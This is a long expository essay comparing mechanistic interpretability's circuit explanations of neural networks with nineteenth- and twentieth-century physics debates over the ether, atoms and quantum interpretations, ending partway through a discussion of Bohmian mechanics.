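# Whether circuit explanations of neural networks are necessary or merely interpretive

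## What a circuit explanation claims and what it could be needed for

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the internal workings of trained neural networks. Researchers in the field describe a network in terms of features, which are properties of the input that the network represents, and circuits, which are the connected parts that combine those features to compute an output. A circuit explanation describes a particular behaviour in these terms. Researchers disagree about what such an explanation is good for. Anyone who has a network's parameters can already compute its output for any input, so the circuit might be a discovery about how the network works, or it might be an optional interpretation of a function that was already fully specified. Physicists have had much the same argument about atoms, the ether and quantum mechanics. Of the nine cases that follow, three come from physics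 and six concern neural networks.

### From input to output

A neural network takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and passes them through layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the results, usually adds a constant, and applies a fixed function to the total. One common function, ReLU, leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The result, called the neuron's activation, feeds into the next layer. After training, the weights stay fixed and only the activations change from input to input.

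The following network has all of these parts and is small enough to check by hand. It takes two non-negative numbers, a and b, and outputs the larger. Its middle layer has two neurons. The gap neuron weights a by 1 and b by −1, so its activation is a − b when a is larger and zero otherwise. The copy neuron passes on b. The output is the sum of the two activations. For the pair (7, 4), the gap neuron gives 3 and the copy neuron gives 4, which sum to 7. For (4, 7), they give 0 and 7, which also sum to 7.

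A training procedure, rather than a person, sets the weights in a neural network of practical size. It starts from random values and gradually adjusts them to reduce the error on many examples. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) note in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but the trained network has millions of weights.

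Language models such as GPT-2 and Claude are transformers, a type of neural network. Software first cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. This list, called the residual stream, runs through the network, and every layer adds to it. Attention heads move information from one token's position to another's. Blocks of ordinary neurons, called MLPs, transform the information at each position separately. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write the residual stream at any layer as the starting list plus everything that earlier components have added. This lets researchers ask how much one component contributed. The last layer converts the final residual stream into a probability for each possible next token.

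### Features, circuits and the tests researchers run on them

A *feature* is a property of the input that researchers take a network to represent, usually as a direction in the space of its activations. In the small network above, "how far a exceeds b" is a feature, and the gap neuron alone represents it. In large networks, single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers look for a fixed pattern across many neurons, which is what "direction" means here. One tool for finding such patterns is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activity as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary of patterns.

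The definition of a feature is loose. The interpretability researcher Chris Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, gives the curve detectors and car detectors of an image classifier as examples, but he is unhappy with calling any function of the input a feature, because a "car and cat detector" would then qualify just as well as a car detector. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that the word is also ambiguous, since some writers use it for the pattern inside the network and others for the thing in the world that the pattern corresponds to.

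A *circuit* is a part of a network, including its internal connections, that researchers credit with a particular computation. *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (Kästner and Crook, 2024) describes one that Olah and his collaborators traced in InceptionV1, an image classifier. This circuit has about 50,000 parameters across five early layers and combines small edge-like patterns into lines, then lines into curves.

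Most of the evidence for claims like this one comes from two kinds of experiment. An *ablation* removes a component's contribution or replaces it with a neutral value. For example, setting the gap neuron to zero lowers the small network's output for the pair (7, 4) from 7 to 4. *Activation patching* copies activity from a run on one input into a run on another. Copying the gap neuron's activation of 5 from the run on (9, 4) into the run on (7, 4) raises the output from 7 to 9.

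*Faithfulness* is how closely a proposed circuit matches the full network on a stated measure. Suppose someone claims that the copy neuron alone is the circuit for "output the larger number". The claim matches the network perfectly whenever b is at least as large as a, and fails on every other pair, so its score depends on which pairs the experimenter picks. The measure matters too. A common one for patching is

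recovery = (patched output − original output) ÷ (source output − original output).

For the patch from (9, 4) into (7, 4), this gives (9 − 7) ÷ (9 − 7) = 1, a perfect score. Patching from (9, 1) instead, where the gap neuron's activation is 8, gives an output of 12 and a recovery of 2.5, even though the neuron does exactly what it did before and only the source has changed. Barez and colleagues warn that this score can fall well outside the range from 0 to 1, and mention a bounded alternative.

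Under a stricter standard, ablating a circuit should destroy the behaviour, and keeping the circuit while replacing everything else with activity from another run should preserve the behaviour. Few small circuits fully pass both tests. Barez and colleagues say circuits typically explain 60 to 80 per cent of the behaviour, but they give no source for the figure.

### What the weights leave open

Interpretability researchers can read every weight in a network, measure everything exactly, and repeat every experiment perfectly. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) compares their position to that of a physicist who knows every particle and force in the universe and can move each atom at will. Yet nobody would say that these researchers understand the networks they study. Lillicrap and Kording likewise observe that one can list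 every operation that leads an image classifier to answer "cat" and still be unable to say how it tells cats from dogs.

Nobody needs a circuit to reproduce a network's outputs, because the weights do that exactly and a circuit usually does it only approximately. The dispute is over what a circuit's shorter, human-readable description lets people do that they could not do without it. The four candidates are reproducing recorded outputs, predicting outputs on new inputs, predicting the effects of interventions, and unifying or understanding facts that would otherwise seem unrelated. These four uses are the standard for judging each of the nine cases.

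Reproducing observed behavior is the weakest reason to want an account of a system's inner workings, in physics as much as in computing. A table of past observations also reproduces them, as does a curve with enough adjustable parameters.

It is harder to judge whether a circuit explanation is needed for new inputs, because running the network on a new input also gives the answer. A description can only help with inputs that nobody has run, but there are a great many of these, since the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with their length. Olah argues that programmers cope with the same problem by reading the code, which describes what a program does without listing every case. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tie their definition of understanding to predicting a network's behaviour "even on arbitrary inputs" or to reaching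 some other practical goal. Testing can show that a model has some capability, but an account of its internals might also support the claim that it lacks one, which a run of failed attempts does not show.

Kästner and Crook's example here is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP classifies an apple as a phone if the apple has a paper label reading "phone" stuck on it. Ordinary reliability tests gave no hint of this. Researchers who examined the model's internals found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which makes the mistake easy to explain and similar mistakes easy to predict. The example would be stronger evidence for prediction if someone had first found the neurons and then used them to predict the mistake, but Kästner and Crook do not describe it in that order.

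Researchers can also test any intervention by making the change and running the network. A circuit description would be useful for finding the right change among billions and predicting its effect. Engineers need something like this to remove a piece of knowledge from a model without harming the rest. But finding a mechanism does not guarantee control over it. Other parts of a network sometimes take over the function of a disabled part, and an edit that works in one setting can fail in another.

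Unification means deriving many separate regularities from fewer assumptions. Lillicrap and Kording illustrate it with noughts and crosses, which has 255,168 possible games but takes only three rules to play unbeatably. Nobody has found a comparable set of rules for Go. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), describes good explanations as ones that compress observations by exploiting their regularities. Ayonrinde and Jaburi admit that compression alone is too weak a standard, since a zip file is shorter than the original but no easier to understand. They also concede that the best explanation depends on the reader's concepts and purposes. "Understanding" is therefore the hardest of the four uses to score, and counting how many facts follow from how few assumptions is a rough substitute.

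### Two programs that add

Two simple programs show the difference between these uses. Both add two-digit numbers, from 10 to 99, which makes 90 × 90 = 8,100 possible pairs. The table program stores the answer for every pair and looks up the one it needs. The carrying program works column by column, as schoolchildren do. Given 47 + 38, it adds 7 and 8 to get 15, writes 5, carries 1, adds 4, 3 and the carried 1 to get 8, and prints 85. It repeats the same steps for however many columns there are.

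The two programs give the same answers to all 8,100 sums. Someone who saw only those answers could describe either program as carrying digits or as using a lookup table, and neither description would lead to a wrong prediction about the answers.

The two programs fail differently when damaged. Erasing the table's entry for 47 + 38 makes the table program fail on that sum but not on the other 8,099. Disabling the step that carries a 1 from the units to the tens makes the carrying program fail on all 3,645 sums whose units add up to ten or more, and each answer is too small by exactly 10. Patching also distinguishes the programs. Copying the carried 1 from the run on 47 + 38 into the run on 42 + 31 makes the carrying program print 83 instead of 73. This patch can't be made in the table program because it has no carried digit to copy.

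Three-digit numbers distinguish the two programs without damaging either one. Given 147 + 238, the carrying program prints 385, while the table program has no entry to look up. The carrying program's description is also more economical, with the 100 sums of single digits and a rule for carrying instead of 8,100 stored facts.

The last test examined only the network's behaviour, so someone without access to its internals could have run it. Williams and colleagues stress that such behaviour, especially in unusual cases and in patterns of error, is among the best evidence about mechanisms. They think it is a mistake to set "behavioural" and "mechanistic" research against each other.

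Sometimes, though, no such test exists. The small network that outputs the larger of two numbers has a mirror image, in which the gap neuron computes b − a (or zero, if a is larger) and the copy neuron passes on a. The two networks give the same output for every pair of non-negative numbers. For (7, 4), the original adds 3 and 4, while the mirror image adds 0 and 7. Ablating the gap neuron in each changes the original's output to 4 but leaves the mirror image's output at 7. The difference is real, but it matters only to someone who will at some point change the network's internals.

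### Mechanisms and levels

A circuit explanation is meant to be what philosophers of science call a *mechanistic explanation*. In the tradition that Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver founded in 2000, such an explanation accounts for a phenomenon by identifying entities and activities and showing how their organisation produces it. In the heart, the entities are chambers and valves, the activities are contracting and opening, and the order in which these happen makes blood flow one way. A formula that only fits the rate of flow would be a descriptive model, which might predict well but leaves out the causal structure.

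Craver also distinguishes an account of how something could work from an account of how it does work. Carrying is a correct account of how a program could add two-digit numbers. As an account of the table program, it predicts every output correctly but misdescribes how the program produces them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make the corresponding distinction for networks. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it yields the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the model's activations, layer by layer.

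The curve circuit in InceptionV1 has evidence of both kinds. One member of the team set the weights of a fresh network by hand, following the algorithm the team had described, and the copy responded to test images much as the original did. By itself, this shows only that the algorithm could produce such responses. The evidence that InceptionV1 uses the algorithm comes from tracing its actual connections and from tests on artificial images that ruled out the rival idea that the neurons were recognising a handful of particular curved objects. Kästner and Crook count the rebuilding as a severe test, one that a false hypothesis would very probably have failed.

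How finely to describe a mechanism is a separate question, and the usual reference is the neuroscientist David Marr, who distinguished three levels in 1982. The computational level covers what the task is and why it makes sense to do it. The algorithmic level covers the representations and steps that accomplish it. The implementation level covers how a physical device carries out the steps. Both adders perform the same task at the computational level but differ at the algorithmic level, and either could run on a chip or on paper. Circuit explanations are claims about the algorithmic level. A neural network's implementation is already known, since it consists of multiplications by known weights.

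Researchers disagree about whether a network has just one correct description at that level. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that it does, at least in an idealised form. Williams and colleagues doubt it, because biologists work with mechanisms nested inside mechanisms and choose the level that suits their purpose. The technical version of this question is called identifiability.

### The two positions

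People who think explanations of a network's internals are necessary argue that testing covers too little, because a language model can receive more inputs than anyone could ever run. Barez and colleagues note that two models may behave identically while one relies on robust features and the other on brittle shortcuts. If those shortcuts fail only on untested inputs, testing will not reveal them in time. The weights determine what the network will do on every untested input, but only in the way a compiled program determines its own behavior, and people who need to trust a compiled program reverse-engineer it. Olah also draws this comparison, calling network parameters a kind of binary code. On this view, a description of the algorithm is the only finite statement of what the network will do on every input.

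Their opponents reply that the weights already determine every output and the result of every possible intervention, so a circuit adds no facts about the network and can only select and relabel existing ones. Different people will select differently, and Barez and colleagues grant that several mechanisms, each consistent with the observed causal effects, can account for one behaviour. A short description also may not exist. Lillicrap and Kording suspect that much of what a network learns about a complicated world does not compress. In 2019 they reported that networks trained on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, could not readily shrink below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and that even the shrunken versions were unreadable. They would rather study the learning rules, which fit on a page or two. Philosophers call this general attitude instrumentalism and its opposite realism.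 An instrumentalist about circuits uses them where they help with prediction or control and sees no loss in dropping them elsewhere.

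## Atoms and the ether: how physics tested two hidden mechanisms

Nineteenth-century physicists argued over whether they needed two things that nobody could observe, the ether and atoms. The ether was a medium that supposedly filled all space and carried light, as air carries sound. Atoms were the particles thought to make up matter. Both ideas helped physicists derive equations that matched experiments, but critics replied that the equations would work just as well without them. Physicists eventually dropped the ether and kept atoms.

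### Maxwell's vortices

The Scottish physicist James Clerk Maxwell wanted a mechanism for magnetism, which Michael Faraday had described with lines of force, the curves that iron filings form around a magnet. These lines behave as though they push one another apart, and so do tubes of spinning fluid. In papers of 1861 and 1862 Maxwell therefore modelled space as filled with such tubes, or vortices. As Longair (2015) explains in *‘…a paper …I hold to be great guns’*, the faster a vortex spun, the stronger the magnetic field along its axis. Neighbouring vortices turning the same way would rub against each other, so Maxwell put small idle wheels between them, like ball bearings, and took these wheels to be particles of electricity. They could travel through a wire and form a current, but they could not travel through an insulator or empty space.

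The model accounted for the known facts of electricity and magnetism. For instance, when the current in one wire changes, the wheels and vortices pass the disturbance to a nearby wire, where a brief reverse current flows.

Maxwell then added a new feature. He supposed that the wheels in an insulator, though unable to travel, could shift slightly against an elastic resistance. While an electric field is changing, the wheels are on the move, and moving electricity is a current. Maxwell called this the displacement current and added it to the law that connects currents with magnetism. In modern notation, two of the laws for empty space then read

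curl E = −∂B/∂t  and  curl B = μ₀ε₀ ∂E/∂t.

E is the electric field and B is the magnetic field. "Curl" measures how strongly a field circulates around a point, and ∂/∂t means rate of change over time. A changing magnetic field therefore produces an electric field. The new part is that a changing electric field also produces a magnetic field. The two fields can sustain each other as a wave with speed c = 1/√(μ₀ε₀).

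The constants μ₀ and ε₀ come from experiments with magnets and charges, without any light. Measurements by Wilhelm Weber and Rudolf Kohlrausch gave a speed of 310,740,000 metres per second. In 1861 Maxwell found that this agreed to within about 1 per cent with the speed of light as Hippolyte Fizeau had measured it, and he concluded that light is a wave in the same medium that produces electricity and magnetism. (Léon Foucault's later figure of 298,000,000 widened the gap to about 4 per cent.)

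Maxwell called the wheels' rolling contact "somewhat awkward" and offered it only as a mechanically conceivable connection, without claiming that the wheels existed. In 1865 he published the theory again as 20 equations in 20 variables, with no vortices or wheels, and mentioned the earlier papers only in an apologetic footnote. He kept the ether, though, and asked readers to take literally the claim that electromagnetic energy is located in the space around magnets and charged bodies. He called it only "a very probable hypothesis" that this energy consists of motion and strain in a medium.

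### Hertz and Duhem on pictures and equations

Heinrich Hertz, the German physicist who produced and detected the electromagnetic waves Maxwell had predicted in the late 1880s, wrote in *Electric Waves* (1893) that "Maxwell's theory is Maxwell's system of equations." He counted any theory that led to the same equations as a form of Maxwell's theory, whatever it assumed about the hidden mechanism.

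The rival theory Hertz had in mind was Hermann von Helmholtz's, in which electric charges act on each other directly across space and also polarise the medium between them. Polarisation separates the positive and negative electricity in each small piece of the medium, and the separated electricity exerts forces of its own. If all the energy lies in the medium, the theory yields Maxwell's equations. Hertz believed that Maxwell rejected forces at a distance and thought only the polarisation of space was real. The two accounts therefore share their mathematics but give different causes for the same effects.

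Hertz imagined removing the ether from a pocket of space between two charged plates. In the general form of Helmholtz's theory, a force would remain in the pocket. In the special case that gives Maxwell's equations, the force becomes vanishingly small, so even this impossible experiment would not distinguish the two accounts. Hertz tried to keep only the elements whose removal would change some possible experimental result. He admitted that this made the theory abstract and colourless, and he allowed physicists to add whatever pictures they liked, provided they did not mistake the pictures for the theory itself.

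The French physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem made a similar division within every theory. The representative part summarises and classifies experimental laws, and the explanatory part describes a reality behind them. One of his examples was refraction, the bending of light as it enters water or glass. The law of refraction fixes the ratio between the sines of the angles at which light arrives and leaves. René Descartes explained the law by a pressure that travels instantaneously through a subtle matter. Ole Rømer's discovery that light takes time to travel disproved this explanation, but the law is still in optics textbooks. Duhem compared the explanatory part to a parasite, and thought that physicists pass on the representative part from one theory to the next.

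Gueguen and Psillos (2017), in *Anti-Scepticism and Epistemic Humility in Pierre Duhem's Philosophy of Science*, object that this division is easy to draw only in hindsight, by labelling whatever survived "representative". Duhem needed to show that explanations contribute nothing to predictions, and one of his own examples counts against that. A crystal called Iceland spar splits a ray of light in two, and only one of the rays obeys the ordinary law of refraction. Christiaan Huygens explained the other by supposing that it spreads through the crystal in ellipsoidal rather than spherical waves, which makes sense only if light is a wave.

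The displacement current is an even better counterexample. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pierre Duhem* recounts his complaint that Maxwell introduced it when no well-established experiment required it. The complaint is accurate, but it counts against Duhem, because Maxwell's mechanical model suggested the term before experiments required it, and the term led to a theory of light and the prediction of new waves. The vortices in the model helped Maxwell find his equations, although he could do without the vortices afterward.

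Duhem also thought Hertz's formula went too far. He argued that a physicist learns nothing from an equation without rules that connect its letters to measurable quantities, and that those rules come from the reasoning that led to the equation. He regarded theories as more than calculating devices and expected them to approach a "natural classification" that reflects real relations between things.

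Hertz's waves at first seemed to vindicate the ether. The Clerk Maxwell Foundation's *Newsletter 2021 Summer* (2021) quotes George FitzGerald's announcement at the British Association in 1888 that Hertz had decided the question by experiment. But Hertz had ruled out only instantaneous action at a distance, since his waves follow from Maxwell's equations whether or not anything material carries them. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley had looked for signs of the Earth's motion through the ether and found none of the expected size. In 1905 Albert Einstein showed with his special theory of relativity that physicists could keep Maxwell's equations unchanged and do without the ether.

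### Why good fits had not established atoms

Ernst Mach, an Austrian physicist and philosopher, thought science should describe the connections between observations as economically as possible. He tolerated atoms as a temporary aid. Wilhelm Ostwald, one of the founders of physical chemistry, wanted to replace them with energetics, a physics based on energy and its transformations.

Van Fraassen (2008) argues in *The perils of Perrin, in the hands of philosophers* that this resistance came mainly from a scientific problem, that atomic theories contained quantities nobody could measure, rather than from philosophical prejudice against anything invisible. In John Dalton's theory of 1808, for example, chemists could measure only the proportions in which elements combine. Eight grams of oxygen combine with one gram of hydrogen to make water. If a water molecule has one atom of each, as Dalton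 assumed, an oxygen atom weighs 8 times as much as a hydrogen atom. If it has two hydrogen atoms, an oxygen atom weighs 16 times as much. Chemists could not tell which was right by weighing. Energetics also had hidden quantities.

Amedeo Avogadro's hypothesis of 1811, that equal volumes of gas contain equal numbers of molecules, helped with the ratios but left the number itself unknown. That number, now called Avogadro's number or N, is how many molecules there are in a standard quantity of a substance, such as 2 grams of hydrogen gas. It also appears in the kinetic theory, which treats a gas as a crowd of flying molecules:

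pV = ⅓ N m ⟨s²⟩.

Here p is the pressure, V the volume, m the mass of one molecule and ⟨s²⟩ the average squared speed. Doubling N and halving m leaves the left side unchanged, so measurements of pressure and volume fit any number of molecules equally well.

Other measurements did not fit. The theory predicts that the ratio of a gas's specific heat at constant pressure to its specific heat at constant volume is (n + 2)/n, where n is the number of independent ways a molecule can move. Smooth hard spheres have n = 3, which gives 1.67, but experiments gave 1.4. Adding three kinds of rotation makes n = 6 and the ratio 1.33. In 1860 Maxwell wrote that the discrepancy "overturns the whole hypothesis". Ludwig Boltzmann later found a model that gave the right value, but it left out the molecular vibrations that other evidence required, so critics dismissed it as an ad hoc repair.

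### One number from many directions

Microscopic grains in water jiggle about and never settle down. This is Brownian motion. In 1905 Einstein worked out how far such a grain should wander if water molecules are continually knocking it about. He assumed that a grain has the same average energy of motion as a molecule, so that a crowd of grains spreads out like a thin gas, while the liquid's viscosity slows each one down. Balancing the two effects gives

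⟨x²⟩ = RTt / (3πηaN).

Here x is the distance a grain has moved along one horizontal line after a time t, and ⟨x²⟩ is the average of x² over many grains. T is the absolute temperature, η (eta) is the viscosity of the liquid, a is the radius of a grain, and R is a constant known from measurements on gases. N was the only quantity in the formula that nobody could measure directly, so an experimenter could measure the rest and solve for it.

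For a grain of radius 0.5 micrometres in water at 20°C, the formula gives a typical displacement of about 0.9 micrometres in one second and 7 micrometres in a minute. The grain gets only about eight times as far in a minute as in a second because it keeps changing direction. For the same reason, earlier attempts to measure the grains' speed had given confusing results. The displacement shrinks to zero as N grows without limit, so if matter had no smallest parts, the grains should sit still.

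The French physicist Jean Perrin had begun with another method that did not depend on Einstein's formula. Air gets thinner with altitude because gravity pulls its molecules down while their motion spreads them out. Perrin guessed that grains of gamboge, a yellow resin, would do the same in a drop of water. The number of grains at height h should be

n(h) = n(0) × exp(−Nwh/RT),

where w is the weight of a grain minus the weight of the water it displaces, and exp is the exponential function. In one series the count roughly halved with every 30 micrometres of height, whereas the density of air takes five or six kilometres to halve.

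The weight w varies with the cube of the grain's radius, so an error of 10 per cent in the radius changes N by about a third. ENS Lyon's *Avogadro number* describes one of Perrin's checks, in which he let grains of known total mass stick to a glass plate and counted 11,000 of them. This gave a radius that agreed with the one he calculated from Stokes's law of fluid resistance, which nobody had tested on such small objects.

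Perrin then measured N from the displacements of grains, using Einstein's formula, and from their rotations. In his 1913 book *Les Atomes* he gave 6.83 × 10²³ from the heights, 6.88 × 10²³ from the displacements and 6.5 × 10²³ from the rotations. *Towards a Mutually Beneficial Integration of History and Philosophy of Science* recounts that these were three of thirteen determinations he assembled. Others came from the viscosity of gases, the blue of the sky, the radiation from hot bodies and radioactive decay. All thirteen values lay between 6 and 7.5 × 10²³. The modern value is 6.02 × 10²³, so Perrin's own three were 8 to 14 per cent too high.

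If there were no molecules, it would be very strange for calculations based on the colour of the sky and the rotation of resin grains to give nearly the same value for Avogadro's number, N. Coko (2020), in *Jean Perrin and the philosophers’ stories*, calls this an exceptionally strong "no-coincidence argument", because the agreement supports both the value of N and the separate assumptions behind each calculation. Perrin admitted that he could not assert without hesitation one of these assumptions, that a visible grain behaves like a very large molecule.

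A measurement can test a theory even if the calculation assumes that theory, as formulas for the number of molecules presuppose molecules. Van Fraassen illustrates this with a simple gas law, PV = RT, in which R is an unknown constant. A pressure of 2, a volume of 3 and a temperature of 30 give R = 0.2. If a second measurement finds a pressure of 3 and a volume of 1, the temperature must be 15 to give the same R. A temperature of 11 would refute the law, even though the experimenter assumed it in calculating R. Perrin's determinations could have failed in this way. Something similar had happened to the chemist Jean-Baptiste Dumas, whose measurements of mercury and sulphur vapour in the 1820s and 1830s gave such inconsistent atomic weights that he wanted to erase the word "atom" from science.

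In the earlier fits, the number and size of the molecules could still be adjusted. Perrin's results fixed the number, and energetics offered no rival prediction of how far a grain should move. Ostwald, who had long resisted atomism, now accepted that atoms were real. *Perrin’s Experiment Handed Ostwald 'Avogadro’s Constant'* (2020) attributes his change of mind to Perrin's work. By most accounts, Mach never accepted that atoms were real.

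Perrin established only part of the atomic theory of his day. His calculations treated molecules as hard elastic spheres, a picture physicists already had reason to doubt. Chen and Hricko conclude in *Experimental criteria for accessing reality* that he confirmed Avogadro's hypothesis but not the other main parts of the atomic theories involved.

### Eliminating the hidden entities

Perrin also showed how to take the molecules out again. Two formulas that give the same N must equal each other, so a physicist can equate them and N disappears. Applied to the heights and displacements of his grains, this gives

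⟨x²⟩ = wHt / (3πηa ln 2),

where H is the height over which the number of grains halves and ln 2 is about 0.69. Every quantity in this law belongs to the visible grains or the liquid. Anyone could test it without having heard of molecules, though it is hard to see why anyone would have thought of it.

In 1953 the logician William Craig proved that such an elimination is possible in general. His proof covers any theory that is written in a formal language, has axioms a machine could recognise, and has a vocabulary divided into observational words such as "grain" and theoretical words such as "molecule". Craig showed how to construct a second theory that uses only the observational words and has exactly the same observational consequences. The method is to list every consequence of the original theory in order, discard those that contain a theoretical word, and adopt the rest as axioms. To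 make the new axioms recognisable, Craig repeats each one as many times as its position in the original list. If the fortieth consequence contains no theoretical words, he writes it out 40 times, joined by "and". A reader can then check the axiom by counting the repetitions and running through the original list as far as the fortieth item.

In *The Theoretician's Dilemma* (1958), the philosopher Carl Hempel set out and resisted an argument that theoretical terms are unnecessary. According to the argument, these terms are meant to connect observations with one another. If they succeed, a law that links the observations directly could replace them. If they fail, they serve no purpose.

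One reply is that a Craig theory is useless in practice. It generally has infinitely many axioms and no organisation, and the only way to produce it is to work out the consequences of the original theory first. It also doesn't help physicists decide what to investigate next. An equation for Brownian motion that contains N can lead them to try measuring N from the blue of the sky, but a list of facts about grains would not.

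Hempel's own answer was that theories support probable inferences as well as strict deductions. Suppose a theory contains only the statements that white phosphorus smells of garlic, dissolves in turpentine and catches fire at about 30°C. A chemist who finds a lump with that smell and solubility will guess that it is white phosphorus and keep it cool. The Craig version keeps all the strict deductions but drops the term "white phosphorus", so it doesn't support this guess, because the theory does not strictly imply that everything with that smell and solubility catches fire.

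The philosopher Frank Ramsey had proposed another method of elimination, which replaces a term like "molecule" with "there is some kind of thing such that...". Mapping Ignorance's *On theory and observation (2)* (2022) describes it as much simpler to handle than Craig's. Ramsey's method removes the word but keeps the claim that something exists. Instrumentalists give that claim little weight and ask only whether the theory gets the observations right. Other philosophers take the claim seriously, so rewriting a theory does not settle what to believe.

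### Four answers about what to believe

Scientific realists believe that successful theories describe unobserved things more or less as they are. Their best-known argument is the no-miracles argument, which Hilary Putnam put in its standard form in 1975. They argue, for example, that the success of atomic theory would be a miracle if nothing like atoms existed, so atoms probably exist.

But the same argument supported the ether. A physicist in 1888 who knew about Maxwell's calculation of the speed of light and Hertz's waves had excellent grounds for believing in the ether, and FitzGerald did. In 1981 Larry Laudan listed successful theories whose central entities scientists later discarded, and he argued that success is therefore no sign of truth. His list is weaker evidence against realism than it looks, because some of the theories on it made few striking predictions. Realists can also reply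 that the discarded entities did not produce the success. But to use that reply for a current theory, they have to identify which part is responsible for its success before scientists discard the theory, which is the problem Duhem never solved.

In 1989 John Worrall defended a compromise called structural realism, the view that scientists can discover how things are related but should make no claim about their underlying nature. Augustin Fresnel had pictured light as vibrations in an elastic ether and used this picture to derive equations for how much light glass reflects. The same equations follow from Maxwell's theory without the elastic ether. Worrall concluded from this that Fresnel was right about the structure of light but wrong about what it was. Such cases are rare, since old equations usually survive only as approximations.

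The mathematician Max Newman raised a deeper problem in 1928. Any eight objects match an unlabeled railway map with eight stations, for example, because one can always pair them up in the pattern of the lines. We therefore learn little more from a claim about pure structure than how many things there are. Structural realists can avoid this by specifying which relations they mean, but then they are describing more than structure.

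The older instrumentalists, who treated theories as tools for organising observations, cannot explain why Perrin's thirteen results agreed. Van Fraassen defends a more careful position, constructive empiricism. He thinks the statement that molecules exist is literally true or false, but that science aims only at empirical adequacy, meaning theories that are correct about everything observable. A scientist can therefore accept atomic theory and use it every day while staying neutral about whether atoms exist. On this reading, Perrin completed a century of work connecting every important quantity in the theory to measurements, which ended the search for an alternative to atoms.

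Constructive empiricism depends on a boundary between the observable and the unobservable, but it is unclear where that boundary falls in the progression from spectacles to optical microscopes to electron microscopes. Van Fraassen also grants that empirical adequacy, like truth, goes far beyond the available evidence, since it covers phenomena everywhere in the universe and at all times. Caution alone therefore cannot explain why we should believe claims about all those phenomena but not claims about molecules.

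### What separated atoms from the ether

Van Fraassen and the realists disagree about belief, but both can accept his test that a good theory's important quantities be measurable and that different ways of measuring them agree. Atomic theory passed this test, while the ether theory did not. The speed of a wave in an elastic medium depends on the ratio of stiffness to density. Physicists could calculate this ratio for the ether from the speed of light, but they could not calculate either quantity separately, because doubling both would leave the speed unchanged. They had the same problem with the number and mass of gas molecules until experimenters found other ways to measure N, but nobody found an independent way to measure the density of the ether.

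A successful new prediction is weaker evidence by itself, because the ether theory also led to one, the waves that Hertz detected. It matters whether the prediction depends on the hidden mechanism. Hertz's waves would have been the same whatever the ether was made of, or if there were no ether. The displacements Einstein predicted depend on the number of molecules, so a different number would have given a different result under the microscope.

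Later physicists also learned to use atoms and smaller particles as tools. Ian Hacking argued in 1983 that this is the best reason for believing in them, citing an experiment in which physicists sprayed electrons and positrons onto a metal ball to change its charge. In 1989 researchers at IBM moved 35 xenon atoms one at a time to spell the company's name. Nobody ever moved, removed or thickened the ether. But this kind of intervention cannot be what persuaded Ostwald, because Perrin could vary his grains and liquids but never manipulated a single molecule.

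Atoms also survived a change of theory. Physicists gave up the idea that atoms have hard surfaces and definite paths when they adopted quantum mechanics, but they kept the number and masses of atoms, so more than a set of equations carried over. They kept Maxwell's equations from the ether theory, along with his claim that energy is located in the field, but abandoned the medium. This is the clearest difference between the two cases in hindsight, but people judging the vortices in 1862 or the molecules in 1909 could not yet use it.

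## Quantum mechanics: rival pictures with the same predictions

Physicists could count atoms by 1913, but since at least 1927 they have disagreed about what the electrons inside an atom do when nobody measures them. They use the same equations of quantum mechanics and get the same predictions, but several incompatible accounts of what is physically happening fit those predictions equally well.

### What the equations leave out

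The standard theory describes a particle by its wave function, ψ, which assigns a complex number to every place where the particle might be. This number is like a clock hand, with a length and a direction, and physicists call the direction the phase. Erwin Schrödinger's equation of 1926 determines how ψ changes over time:

iħ ∂ψ/∂t = Hψ.

Here ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, and H represents the energy of the system. The Born rule turns ψ into a prediction. The probability of finding the particle near a given place is proportional to |ψ|², the square of the hand's length.

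Suppose an experimenter fires electrons one at a time at a barrier with two slits. Each electron makes a single spot on a screen behind the barrier, and after thousands of electrons the spots form stripes. The wave function passes through both slits, and in some places its two parts cancel, so |ψ|² is zero and no electron lands there. If the experimenter closes one slit, electrons do reach those places. The theory predicts all this correctly, but it does not specify which slit an electron went through, or whether it went through only one.

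The theory also has a gap, called the measurement problem. Schrödinger's equation, applied to the electron and a detector together, gives a wave function spread over every reading the detector could show. Experimenters see only one reading, so textbooks add a second rule that the wave function collapses during a measurement to the part that matches the result. But the textbooks do not define which physical processes count as measurements.

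### Bohm's particles

Bohm (1952), in *A Suggested Interpretation of the Quantum Theory in Terms of "Hidden" Variables*, revived an idea that Louis de Broglie had presented in 1927 and soon abandoned. Particles always have definite positions, and the wave function steers them. For one particle moving along a line, the guiding equation is

v = (ħ/m) ∂φ/∂x,

where v is the particle's velocity, m its mass and φ the phase of ψ at the place where the particle is. The particle moves faster where the phase changes more steeply. In the two-slit experiment each electron goes through one slit while the wave goes through both, and the wave steers the electrons away from the dark stripes. An electron's starting point determines where it lands.

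These moving particles reproduce the statistics of the standard theory for three reasons. The first is mathematical. Schrödinger's equation implies that |ψ|² flows like a fluid, without any of it appearing or disappearing, and the guiding equation gives each particle the velocity of this fluid. A crowd of particles that starts out spread according to |ψ|² therefore stays spread that way. For example, a bell-shaped wave function at rest in empty space gradually widens. When its width has doubled, a particle that began 1 nanometre from the centre is 2 nanometres away, and one that began at 3 is at 6, so the crowd has also doubled in width.

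The second reason is the assumption that particles start out distributed according to |ψ|². Bohm's followers compare this "quantum equilibrium" to the thermal equilibrium of a gas, but they disagree about how to justify the assumption.

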